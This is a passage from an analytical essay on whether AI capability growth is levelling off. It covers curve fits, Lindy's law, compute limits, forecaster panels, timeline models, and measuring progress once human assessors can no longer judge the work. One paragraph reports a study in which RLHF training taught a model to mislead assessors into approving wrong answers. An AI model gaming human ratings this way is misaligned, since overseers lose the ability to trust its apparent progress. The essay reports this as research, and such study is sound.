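The stacked model is harder to judge as a forecast. Ge and colleagues write that its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and flattens afterwards. METR's original trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months, implies nearly 7 hours by that date if GPT-5 was typical for its time, or about 10 hours after allowing for the new tasks. Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by May, already above both curves before they were due to separate. The pretraining measure also began to improve faster than ever in 2026, although the base-model curve should have been well past its bend by then.

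A further limitation is that the theorem behind the model does little to support the fit. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids grows exponentially, then more and more slowly, and finally levels off. In that simplified version every technology is present from the start and each one that matures lowers the growth rate, so the number of doublings per month can only fall. METR's chart shows it rising around 2024. The fitted version can reproduce a speed-up because, unlike the simplified version, it switches reasoning on partway through.

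None of this refutes Ge and colleagues' more modest claim that exponential forecasts are fragile. They call continued exponential growth "a plausible viewpoint" and say that data alone cannot rule out either curve. They also concede that nobody has validated multiplying the two technologies, and that two components are too few to describe everything developers do. An excellent fit that failed within months is good evidence that forecasts from this chart are fragile in general, including their own.

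The paper's title nevertheless became firmer in the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The abstract still says that the inflection point has passed, and now also calls for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts.

### Plateaus called too early

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the Pennsylvania fit first in a mock hall of fame of misidentified sigmoids. Alexander accepts that every exponential must end, but objects to the assumption that it will end around the time someone happens to analyse it.

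Solar power comes second. According to Alexander, the International Energy Agency repeatedly projected in its annual World Energy Outlook that new installations would level off, but they kept growing. Third is the United Nations, which kept predicting that falling birth rates would soon stabilise in countries where they went on falling. He says South Korea's birth rate may finally have stabilised last year, while Colombia's and Chile's are still falling.

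These examples are a little unfair as evidence about curve-fitting, because the energy agency describes its projections as scenarios based on stated policies, and UN demographers build in a judgement about how low birth rates are likely to go. Alexander also picked failures, so his list can't show how often such predictions go wrong. It does suggest that experts can predict a bend too early year after year without becoming much more cautious after each failure.

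Sandberg and colleagues add cases where forecasters did rely on sigmoids. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 predicted that COVID-19 would peak that October, with 14.12 million infections worldwide in total. By September 2021 the number was at least ten times higher. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. World production kept rising. American production did peak in 1970, and for decades Hubbert seemed right about it. Then new drilling methods opened up shale deposits, and in 2018 the country produced more crude oil than ever before, so the almost fifty years in between count as a lull under the definitions used here.

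People who follow AI closely have made similar mistakes. A commenter quoted in *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* had bet the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo that time horizons would plateau before reaching eight hours. After seeing the result for Claude Opus 4.5, the commenter expected to lose. In mid-January, the METR employee who wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again* made forecasts for all of 2026, and a month later found those for software engineering "much too conservative".

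### One that did level off

Alexander also gives an example on the other side, the airspeed record. It rose through several generations of engine, from propellers to turbojets to ramjets, and each generation improved until it neared its limits and a better one replaced it. Then the replacements stopped coming, and the record has stood at about 3,500 km/h since an American SR-71 set it in 1976.

Growth in the air speed record ended abruptly. A British jet held the record in 1945 at 975 km/h. By 1965 it was 3,332 km/h, almost three and a half times as high. The SR-71 raised it by another 6% in 1976, and nobody has broken it in the half-century since. Someone fitting a curve in 1965 would have seen two decades of rapid growth and had little reason to expect that it was nearly over.

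Engineers could have predicted more than was possible from the curve alone, because they knew that air friction severely heats an aircraft's skin at such speeds and that each further gain would need costlier materials and engines. As Alexander describes it, an engineer could have worked out where ramjets reach their limit, and an economist could have added that no country had enough reason to pay for whatever came next. Faster flight was physically possible. In 1967 the rocket-powered X-15 flew at twice the record speed, but the flight did not count because the aircraft was dropped from a bomber instead of taking off by itself.

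The case supports the argument from money better than the argument from technical limits. It also weakens any rule that trends tend to continue, including Lindy's law, under which a trend will last about as long again as it already has. Alexander falls back on that law when the mechanism is unknown.

### How long confirmation takes

Even if nobody can foresee a bend from the curve, observers can try to confirm one soon after it happens. How soon depends on how steep the old trend was, how often new models appear and how widely their results scatter around the trend.

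Suppose the time horizon has been growing by 0.25 doublings a month and suddenly stops. A new leading model appears every two months, and measured horizons scatter around the true trend by 0.5 doublings. Two months after the stop, the newest model is 0.5 doublings below the old trend on average. The next is 1.0 below and the one after that 1.5. The strength of the combined signal, in standard errors, is the square root of the summed squares divided by the scatter:

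√(0.5² + 1.0² + 1.5²) / 0.5 = 3.7

Chance alone would produce a deviation this large about once in 5,000 tries, so six months is enough for a clear result. A slowdown from three doublings a year to one is harder to detect. After six months, the deviation would be 2.5 standard errors, which chance would produce about once in 80 tries.

These figures hold only if the observer knows the old trend exactly. In practice, the observer has to estimate it from earlier models, which scatter just as much. The last column of the table shows the signal of a complete stop when the observer estimates the trend from the twelve previous models.

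| Months since the change | Complete stop | Slowdown to one doubling a year | Complete stop, trend estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 3.4 |

Having to estimate the trend therefore delays a clear result by more than two months. More scatter would delay it further. With an error of 0.9 doublings, like that of Claude Opus 4.5, even an observer who knew the old trend would have a signal of only 2.1 after six months.

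A gradual bend is even harder to date. If growth follows a logistic curve and the observer knows the original exponential, the signal reaches about 3 standard errors at the inflection point, when the doubling time has already lengthened to eight months. An observer who doesn't know the original exponential would have to wait longer, because the early slowdown would already have lowered their estimate of the trend.

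The calculation also assumes that the observer knows when progress stopped. Someone who checks the chart every month for a stop at any point in the past year is in effect running many tests, and one of them will eventually indicate a stop by chance.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested whether its index would reveal a sudden doubling in the speed of AI progress, using simulated scores on imaginary benchmarks. The procedure fitted two straight lines to the leading models, chose the most likely date for the break, and raised an alarm if the second line was steep enough compared with the first. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of speed within two to three months. But it also raised an alarm in 38% of the simulations with no change in speed, and in up to 54% under some conditions.

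Such a detector is useful for deciding when to look more closely, as the researchers recommend, but an alarm alone is weak evidence that the pace has changed. If the pace really changed in one of every twenty periods and the detector caught every change, false alarms in 38% of the other periods would mean that only about 12% of its alarms were genuine.

The simulations covered only accelerations. In principle the method should be about as sensitive to a stop, but in practice a stop is probably harder to notice. An acceleration produces new records that people can test, while a stop produces none and so can look like a gap between releases.

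### The lull of 2023–24

These methods can at best show that growth has slowed or stopped, which doesn't settle whether it will stay that way. In one past episode in AI, a sound statistical test would have led people to the wrong answer about whether a slowdown would last.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. For more than a year, no released model was much better. On Epoch's index, the best score rose from 125.8 to about 129 in fourteen months, then reached 142.7 by December 2024. The Rosetta Stone paper, which uses the index's original scale, gives these values for some of the leading models:

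| Model | Released | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.67 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | October 2024 | 1.97 |
| o1, high setting | December 2024 | 2.28 |

According to the paper's formula for converting capability into time horizons, one doubling of the time horizon is about 0.19 units on this scale. Claude 3 Opus, released a year after GPT-4, was thus less than 0.4 doublings ahead of it. At the current pace, the lead would have been three doublings, and at the slower pace METR found for 2019 to 2025, it would have been 1.7. Even against the slower pace, the shortfall was 1.3 doublings, more than twice the scatter assumed above. Anyone who declared a plateau whenever progress had been far below trend for a year would have declared one in the spring of 2024.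 But between May and December of that year, the best models gained another 2.7 doublings.

Anyone applying the rule would have been right that progress had slowed. But they could not have seen from the curve that OpenAI was about to release reasoning models. Telling a lull from a plateau required that kind of knowledge, which few people outside the company had.

A record line can also go flat because one developer has pulled far ahead, as happened when GPT-4 came out. If a developer gets a year ahead of the trend, the record will stand for about a year even if everyone else improves at the normal pace. The Rosetta Stone paper's capability table has some evidence of this. Anthropic's Claude 2.0, from July 2023, scored 1.40, well below GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus, eight months later, scored 0.27 higher, a rate of about 0.4 a year, compared with the paper's long-run average of 0.55 for the leading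 models. The record barely moved in that time, although Anthropic was still improving quickly.

Comparing each developer's new model with its own previous one would therefore have been a useful check on the record line. It would not have settled whether progress had reached a real limit, because catching up with a rival is easier than going beyond it. A follower knows that the result is possible and can often learn something about how the leader achieved it. If Anthropic's models had stalled once they reached GPT-4's level, the same figures would have been consistent with a real limit.

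The end of the lull is no easier to date than its beginning. When the Rosetta Stone researchers ran their detector on the real data, it put the break in April 2024, with progress of 0.35 units a year before and 0.69 after. The later rate is 1.95 times the earlier one, just under the doubling they had chosen as their threshold. The break falls five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, although the researchers think reasoning models explain much of the faster progress. The method fits only two straight lines, so it could not represent a pause followed by a recovery, and it treated the whole period before April 2024 as slow growth.

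## How forecasters have put dates on a levelling off

Forecasters need information beyond the capability curve to date a levelling off, such as a list of warning signs or an estimate of when electricity will run short. Few forecast a plateau directly, since most are trying to estimate when very capable AI will arrive. Their views on a levelling off show mainly in how much probability they put on late dates.

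### Warning signs named in advance

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the idea of a technological singularity, the point at which machines more intelligent than people take over progress and human forecasting fails. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. If it was never going to come, he thought, people would see hardware performance begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complicated chips and so could not improve their already very powerful machines any further.

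Part of this came true around 2005, when processor clock speeds stalled at three to four gigahertz after rising for decades. But the main obstacle was heat, not the difficulty of design, and manufacturers kept raising total performance by putting many processors on one chip. Anyone checking Vinge's list against clock speeds in 2006 would have seen the symptom he predicted, but not the cause that made it significant.

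In a later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) moved the cause of a levelling off from hardware to software. In this scenario, which he called the "Age of Failed Dreams", ambitious software projects would fail so badly that nobody could use more powerful computers. Demand for new chips would fall, manufacturers would slow down, and hardware would stagnate even though no physical limit was near. So far the opposite has happened. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI systems completing very large software projects whose results are easy to check, and the big cloud companies are buying hardware faster than ever. Vinge's scenario could still begin later, since it needs only a few years of disappointing software.

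*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from the start of 2025, lists indicators that are easier to score. It describes a slow and a fast path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. On the fast path, major progress should have been visible on many indicators in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026.

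The results are mixed. Spending on data centres has kept multiplying, and reasoning models have advanced in mathematics well beyond the essay's criterion. Success on tasks without clear right answers has been much patchier, and few businesses use agents throughout their work. The essay's list also included a larger model that was better at many things at once, preferably by the end of 2025. GPT-4.5 was a poor candidate, and pretraining only began to improve quickly in 2026, so someone scoring the list at the end of 2025 would have marked this item as a sign of slow progress.

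The author thought the most important indicator was how much AI speeds up AI research, but doubted that outsiders could see it. On the slow path, which runs to 2035, AI only doubles the speed of the laboratories' researchers. METR estimates that AI has already sped up Anthropic's overall progress by close to that factor, and overall progress is harder to speed up than the work of individual researchers. If METR is right, at least one laboratory has left the slow path on this indicator in less than two years.

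### Lindy's law

Lindy's law, the default in Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay when the mechanism is unknown, can be turned into a probability. Suppose someone comes across a trend at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that is already over is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the trend is T years old, it will end within the next x years only if that share is more than T/(T + x). The probability of this is

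x / (T + x)

Alexander dates the era of scaling from 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote. The chance of its ending within two years was therefore 2/9, or 22%. The chance of its lasting at least another seven was one half. (Seven years is the median. The average under this formula is infinite, because extremely long lives remain too likely.)

The answer depends heavily on the starting date. Counted to December 2026, it could be any of these:

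| Trend counted from | Age | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest | 14 years | 12% |
| Early 2019, the start of the scaling era | 8 years | 20% |
| April 2024, when Epoch's index began to rise faster | 2 years 8 months | 43% |
| October 2025, when progress at Anthropic sped up | 1 year 2 months | 63% |

Every acceleration makes progress look closer to its end because the rows are about different claims. Someone who predicts that AI will keep improving at all can count from 2012 or 2019. Someone who predicts that it will keep improving at the latest rate has only fourteen months of evidence, and a rate that new may well change. It could also increase, as it did in April 2024 and October 2025, so 63% is not the chance of a plateau. The older starting dates are the relevant ones for that, and they give a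 chance of roughly 12 to 20%.

Even that range assumes that people ask the question at a random moment. They may be more likely to ask when a trend has just become spectacular, and nobody knows whether that tends to happen early or late in the trend. Counting from the start of the jet age in 1945, the airspeed record had a 9% chance under the law of stalling within two years of 1965, but it had already almost stopped rising. One such case is weak evidence against the law, and testing it properly would take a large collection of trends chosen without regard to how they ended. Alexander himself says he does not know what the law's mathematical assumption would mean for AI.

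### When the inputs run short

Forecasters can improve on a guess by studying power supply and chip production. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI examined whether the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year. They considered limits from electricity, chips, data and the delays that arise when very many chips work together. They concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations, roughly 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. Electricity and chips were the tightest constraints.

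The estimates behind this were very wide. For chips alone, estimates of the largest feasible training run ranged from 10^29 to 5 × 10^31 operations, a factor of 500. But at fourfold growth a year, demand grows 500-fold in only about four and a half years, and a tenfold error in the estimate moves the date by 20 months. Such dates are fairly precise because exponentially growing demand soon overtakes even a generous estimate of supply.

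Epoch's later work kept roughly the same date but raised its estimates of what scaling would require. In 2025, with the Electric Power Research Institute, it projected that the largest single training run would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. The earlier study had projected 1 to 5 gigawatts for a single site, so developers would probably have to spread a run over several sites. *What will AI look like in 2030?*, also from 2025, still described continued scaling as likely, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Both studies mainly examined what developers could do, rather than whether they would find it worth the money.

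*The case for AGI by 2030* (2025), by Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, sets out a popular argument based on these limits. Developers can keep multiplying their inputs until about 2030, but not for much longer. Either this rapid growth produces transformative systems by around then, or progress slows and such systems may take much longer.

Suppose compute grows fourfold a year from 2024 to 2030 and 1.4-fold a year after that. It would grow about 4,000-fold in the first six years, and growing 4,000-fold again would take almost 25 more. If the compute needed for transformative AI is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range, the chance of reaching it in a given year drops after 2030 to about a quarter of its earlier level.

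The argument is weakest on software. Better software accounts for most of the progress towards AGI in most simulations behind the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), and AI could speed up software progress just as hardware growth slows. The argument also doesn't imply a plateau in the strict sense, since compute would still be growing by 40% a year.

Other forecasters expect a slowdown sooner. Toby Ord wrote in a 2026 discussion of his series on AI and compute that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January 2026 update, gives a reason for a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. While reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a training budget, a developer can increase it fiftyfold without spending more by shifting half the budget to it. After that, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. The post put growth in time horizons at about tenfold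 a year. The reported pace on METR's new tasks in November was the same, so the slowdown had not shown up in 2026, though the forecast also covers 2027.

Whether automation speeds up AI research before growth in compute slows may matter more than the date of either. Redwood Research, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), assumed that time horizons would double every 170 days and calculated that systems would manage month-long tasks at 80% reliability in four years. Automation might then begin to speed up AI research substantially, at about the time growth in compute was likely to start slowing. But Redwood Research later put the doubling time during 2025 at roughly 3.5 months. At that rate, the same improvement would take two and a half years, and automation would arrive well before the slowdown in compute.

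### Expert panels

One advantage of asking many experts is that the answer doesn't depend on a single theory. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median chance of 80% that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it arrives by then, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records on earlier questions. Under the survey's demanding definition, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

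Treated as one person's view, the experts' figures give only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. That leaves a lot of room for a plateau, though it isn't a forecast of one. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would double 72 times by 2050, and the best systems could do tasks longer than any that people have ever attempted. A forecaster with a median of 2050 must believe either that growth will slow enormously or that task length misses most of what AGI requires, and the published median doesn't show which.

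The wording of the question also makes a large difference. According to the AI Futures Project, the median date for AGI in a 2023 survey of AI academics was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition used. That 69-year gap is much larger than any disagreement between the experts and the superforecasters.

The panel has forecast too little progress on questions that already have answers. On one coding test, the median expert forecast a score of 14%, and systems reached 33%. The institute concluded in another 2026 report that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. According to an article on gentic.news, a minor news site, superforecasters made a similar error when they forecast a time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, apparently at 80% success. On Naam's rough reading, Claude Mythos Preview had already passed that by May.

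These errors are a reason to raise the panel's short-term benchmark forecasts. They are a weaker reason to change its date for AGI, because experts can underestimate coding scores and still be right that management or original research will be difficult for AI.

### Reports that give a range

Official assessments usually avoid choosing a date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats several courses as plausible up to 2030. Progress could slow or plateau, for example because of shortages of data or energy. It could also continue at its present rate, or accelerate sharply if AI began to speed up AI research.

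Such a range is useful for some decisions. Suppose a government can spend £1 billion on defences that would prevent £20 billion of damage if progress accelerates and would be useless otherwise. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of acceleration is above 5%. A minister who takes "plausible" to mean more than 5% can approve it without a more precise estimate.

Now suppose the decision is whether to build a power station that would earn money if demand from AI keeps growing and lose the same amount in a plateau. This time the minister needs to know whether the chance of continued growth is above one half, which a list of plausible outcomes doesn't show. The list might even mislead, because a reader who sees three outcomes side by side may assume that each has a chance of about a third.

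A range without probabilities is also hard to score. A plateau, steady growth and an intelligence explosion would all be consistent with it, so readers will learn little from the outcome about how far to trust the next edition. The range is mainly useful for identifying plans that work in only one of these cases.

### Timeline models

The most detailed dates come from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The group's model starts from METR's time horizons and estimates how long a task a system must be able to complete before it could replace a company's human programmers. It then adjusts the trend for a probable slowdown in the growth of compute, labour and data, for faster progress from automated research, and for the possibility that longer tasks become easier relative to shorter ones. The group runs thousands of simulations with different values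 for these factors to produce a range of dates.

In August 2026 the group added a simpler method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that uplift would be 20 when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 grows from 1 to 19 in 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which leads to May 2028.

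The date depends on the doublings continuing at the same pace. If each took 30% longer than the one before, the milestone would move to mid-2029, and if each took twice as long, to 2034. The record of uplift covers only about three doublings and comes largely from employees' own estimates, so it can't rule out a moderate slowdown.

Combining this with their other methods and their own judgement, the three forecasters gave these dates for the same milestone:

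| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The last column is the closest the group comes to forecasting a levelling off. Lifland gave a 50% chance that programming would be fully automated by the start of 2030, and a 10% chance that it would take until after October 2070. The AI Futures Project explained in reply to a reader that one reason for these long tails is that it projects slower growth in compute and human labour further into the future. If full automation doesn't arrive during the current period of rapid growth, it may take a long time. This is the "by 2030 or much later" argument again, although Kokotajlo gave it much less weight.

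The medians have moved a great deal. The group's model at the time of *AI 2027* put a similar milestone in 2027 or 2028, and the model that replaced it in December 2025 put it in 2032. Kokotajlo's own median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 between that December and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August it had moved to November 2027.

Then METR published its report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take it to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of so large an effect by November 2026 had been less than 4%. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher, a system that makes a company's human researchers unnecessary, to arrive in 2027. They put the chance that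 AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

Part of the new forecast comes from keeping only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress by the amount METR estimated. The median date in those futures is February 2027, or later if the simulations must also match a much smaller effect in May 2026. But these futures had been very unlikely under the model, and Lifland and colleagues could not establish why it had been wrong. If the model leaves out the cause, the remaining simulations may match November only by chance and predict later progress poorly. Simpler extrapolations, most of which ignore further speed-up from automation, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

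These forecasts all assume that nobody deliberately slows development. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns against treating a possible outcome as the baseline.

The group's record is better than its changing medians might suggest, though that judgement depends on what is measured. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. A critic quoted by Second Thoughts replied that this figure came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, and that the speed-up from AI was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The November update puts the same speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Naam finds that the length of real research task OpenAI's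 systems could complete at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the scenario implied. Differences in the companies and measures used explain some of this, but it is still remarkable that forecasters can disagree about whether the world is ahead of a dated scenario or well behind it.

### What the past curve leaves open

Erdil contrasts forecasting AI by extending past progress with reasoning from what a task fundamentally requires, such as how much computing the brain does. He thinks extending past progress is often more reliable for tasks that systems can already do at some minimal level, and that reasoning from requirements is much better for tasks they can't yet do.

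Forecasts that extend a past trend need an assumption that the data do not contain. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human level in the previous 20 years. He extended their answers and estimated that reaching it would take a century or more, assuming that future progress would resemble the past. In 1999 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power, extended the growth of hardware, and arrived at 2029, assuming that software would be ready once the hardware was. The roboticist Hans Moravec also worked from the brain's computing power. In 1988 he predicted human-level machines by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

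Today's methods have similar gaps. Lindy's law requires a starting date and an observer who looks at a random time. Forecasters can use a limit on electricity to date a levelling off only if software cannot make up for it. Kokotajlo's calculation requires knowing the level of uplift that would make programmers unnecessary, which no company has reached.

An example from the AI Futures Project shows that a trend can fit past data well without showing when growth will level off. Leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year in late 2025, growing roughly 4.1-fold annually. If that growth rate continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031, close to the output of the entire world economy. Every earlier technology industry that grew so fast levelled off long before that point. Whether AI will do the same depends on how much of the world's work it can take over,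 which can't be determined from the sales figures so far.

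## How to tell whether systems are still improving when people can no longer judge them

The systems' work is more direct evidence of improvement than sales or power supplies, but someone has to grade it. If progress stops while assessors can still tell better work from worse, they can confirm this later by comparing new work with old. If it stops beyond the level they can judge, their ratings will already have levelled off when the systems reached that level. Flat ratings are therefore equally consistent with a plateau and with continued improvement.

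### How an improvement disappears from the ratings

Public comparisons of AI systems often use Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Only the gap between two ratings means anything. If assessors prefer one system's work to another's a share p of the time, the gap is

D = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

An even split gives a gap of zero, and odds of ten to one give 400 points.

Suppose a new system is truly better than the old one, and assessors who can follow the work prefer it 80% of the time. When they can't follow it, they guess, and so prefer it 50% of the time. The same improvement then produces very different ratings:

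| Share of the work assessors can follow | How often they prefer the new system | Rating gain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 241 points |
| Half | 65% | 108 points |
| A tenth | 53% | 21 points |
| None | 50% | 0 points |

If a developer made four such improvements in a row while the assessors moved down this table, the line on the chart would rise 370 points and level off. It would look like the upper half of a sigmoid, even though the systems had improved by the same amount each time.

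Collecting more votes can reveal smaller preferences, but only while someone can still follow some of the work. About 45 comparisons are enough to tell a 65% preference from an even split at two standard errors, and a 53% preference takes about 1,100.

Comparing experts' ratings with amateurs' can help show whether systems have stopped improving or people can no longer judge them. If experts still see large gains between versions where amateurs see none, the amateurs have reached their limit. If both groups' ratings flatten at the same time, a plateau becomes more likely, though one large jump could also have taken systems beyond what either group can judge. Testers can also plant known differences, such as a serious error in one of two otherwise identical reports. If assessors catch the planted errors but see no difference between this year's system and last year's, that is decent evidence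 that progress has stopped. This check is limited because people can only plant errors they can think of.

### What real assessors do

Lay people can rate systems well when the differences between them are large. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues had experts re-judge comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and a clearly weaker model. Visitors agreed with the experts roughly 73 to 83% of the time, a little less often than the experts agreed with each other.

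Progress is harder to judge in literature. In a 2024 study in *Scientific Reports*, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed ordinary readers poems by ten well-known poets and imitations by ChatGPT. The readers told them apart correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and rated the imitations more highly. By those ratings, an AI that progressed from ChatGPT's verse to Shakespeare's would have appeared to get worse.

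Experts can notice differences in quality that lay readers miss. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues asked trained writers and AI models to imitate famous authors, then showed readers the passages without saying who wrote them. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human writers, while lay readers' verdicts were mixed. After the researchers trained ChatGPT on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI. Lay readers also shifted towards the AI, but their earlier ratings would have hidden most of the room it still had to improve.

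Ratings can also rise when nothing has improved. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF trains a model on human ratings. Their assessors had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. The training did not make the model better at the tasks, but assessors approved its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming. A chart of approval would have shown progress while that model's ability had plateaued, so rising ratings need checking as much as flat ones do.

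Assessors can get help from the systems themselves. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a model argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. That is a large gain, but these judges lacked only the text. The result leaves open the more important question here, which is whether a debate would help someone who had the text but couldn't understand it.

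### Proofs that a machine can check

Other measures rely only partly on the assessor's opinion, or not at all, though a system may still score below its ability on any of them. The most reliable is formal proof checking, because the program that checks a proof can be far simpler than whoever or whatever wrote it. In Lean, a small piece of code called the kernel tests whether every step follows from basic axioms, according to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

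The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the largest demonstration so far. It is too long for anyone to read, and its human author does not fully understand it. Levent Alpöge said that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and that he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Yet a day after he released it, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they had full confidence in it. (Mathlib is Lean's library of established mathematics.)

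A Lean proof can run without errors and still prove the wrong thing if its author has misstated the theorem or assumed what needed proving, as the Japanese page *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (Head Topics, 2026) explains. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore used a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had already vetted, and confirmed with two independent tools that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false one. One of these two took only 3 minutes and 15 seconds, Head Topics reports.

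Someone still has to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians think it means, but they only need to understand a short statement rather than 17 million lines of argument.

A checker, however, only passes or fails each result, so a fresh pass every month does not show that the systems are getting better. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, released in October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors. If two referees spent a week on each manuscript, the work would take about 30 working years in total. Counting only the machine-checked results avoids that work, but it gives a minor lemma the same weight as a famous conjecture, and deciding which results matter again depends on people's opinions.

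Proof length is one measure that outsiders could track without asking anyone's opinion. The shortened Riemann proof that thezvi reported is about 230 times shorter than the original, and Lean can confirm that it proves the same theorem. Successive models could be compared fairly by giving each the same long proof and recording the shortest version it finds. However, no model could improve on the theorem's shortest possible proof, and a growing Mathlib would let later models shorten their proofs by relying more on the library.

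### Open problems and records

An unsolved problem has no published solution for a model to memorise, and generations of failed attempts show it is hard. When a system solves one, and a checker or mathematicians confirm the solution, nobody has to judge how impressive the work looks. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Claude worked for about six weeks on a problem that had been open for 167 years.

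Solutions to open problems are poor evidence of a trend, though, because companies announce them but seldom publish the list of problems their systems failed on, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate. The credit is also hard to divide, since Alpöge chose which avenues to explore. And a problem listed as open may already have been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. The mathematician who runs the website that lists them pointed out that he had marked them "open" only because he didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing solutions in published papers.

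Testing every new model on the same list of problems, with the same budget, would remove the bias from selective announcements. But models would solve the easier problems first, and some of the remaining ones might be impossible. A long run without a solution could then be due more to the difficulty of the remaining problems than to a lack of improvement in the systems.

Records that anyone can time show progress in finer steps. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set performance level as quickly as possible on standard hardware. They have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR gave six AI models the record as it stood in March 2026 and up to $10,000 each to improve on it. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and their apparent gains turned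 out to be noise. Of the newer models, GPT-5.5 sped up training by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%.

Those gains are small, and METR puts the human cost of each 1% at only about $2,500. But the experiment separated newer models from older ones without asking anyone whether their ideas were good. (The project's maintainer, who did give an opinion, thought about 70% of the ideas usable and many of them not very original.)

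The common starting point makes this a fair test. The easy savings go first, so a system of constant ability that kept working on its own latest record would make smaller and smaller gains. Anyone watching only the record might attribute the slowdown to the system rather than to the task becoming harder.

### Systems against each other

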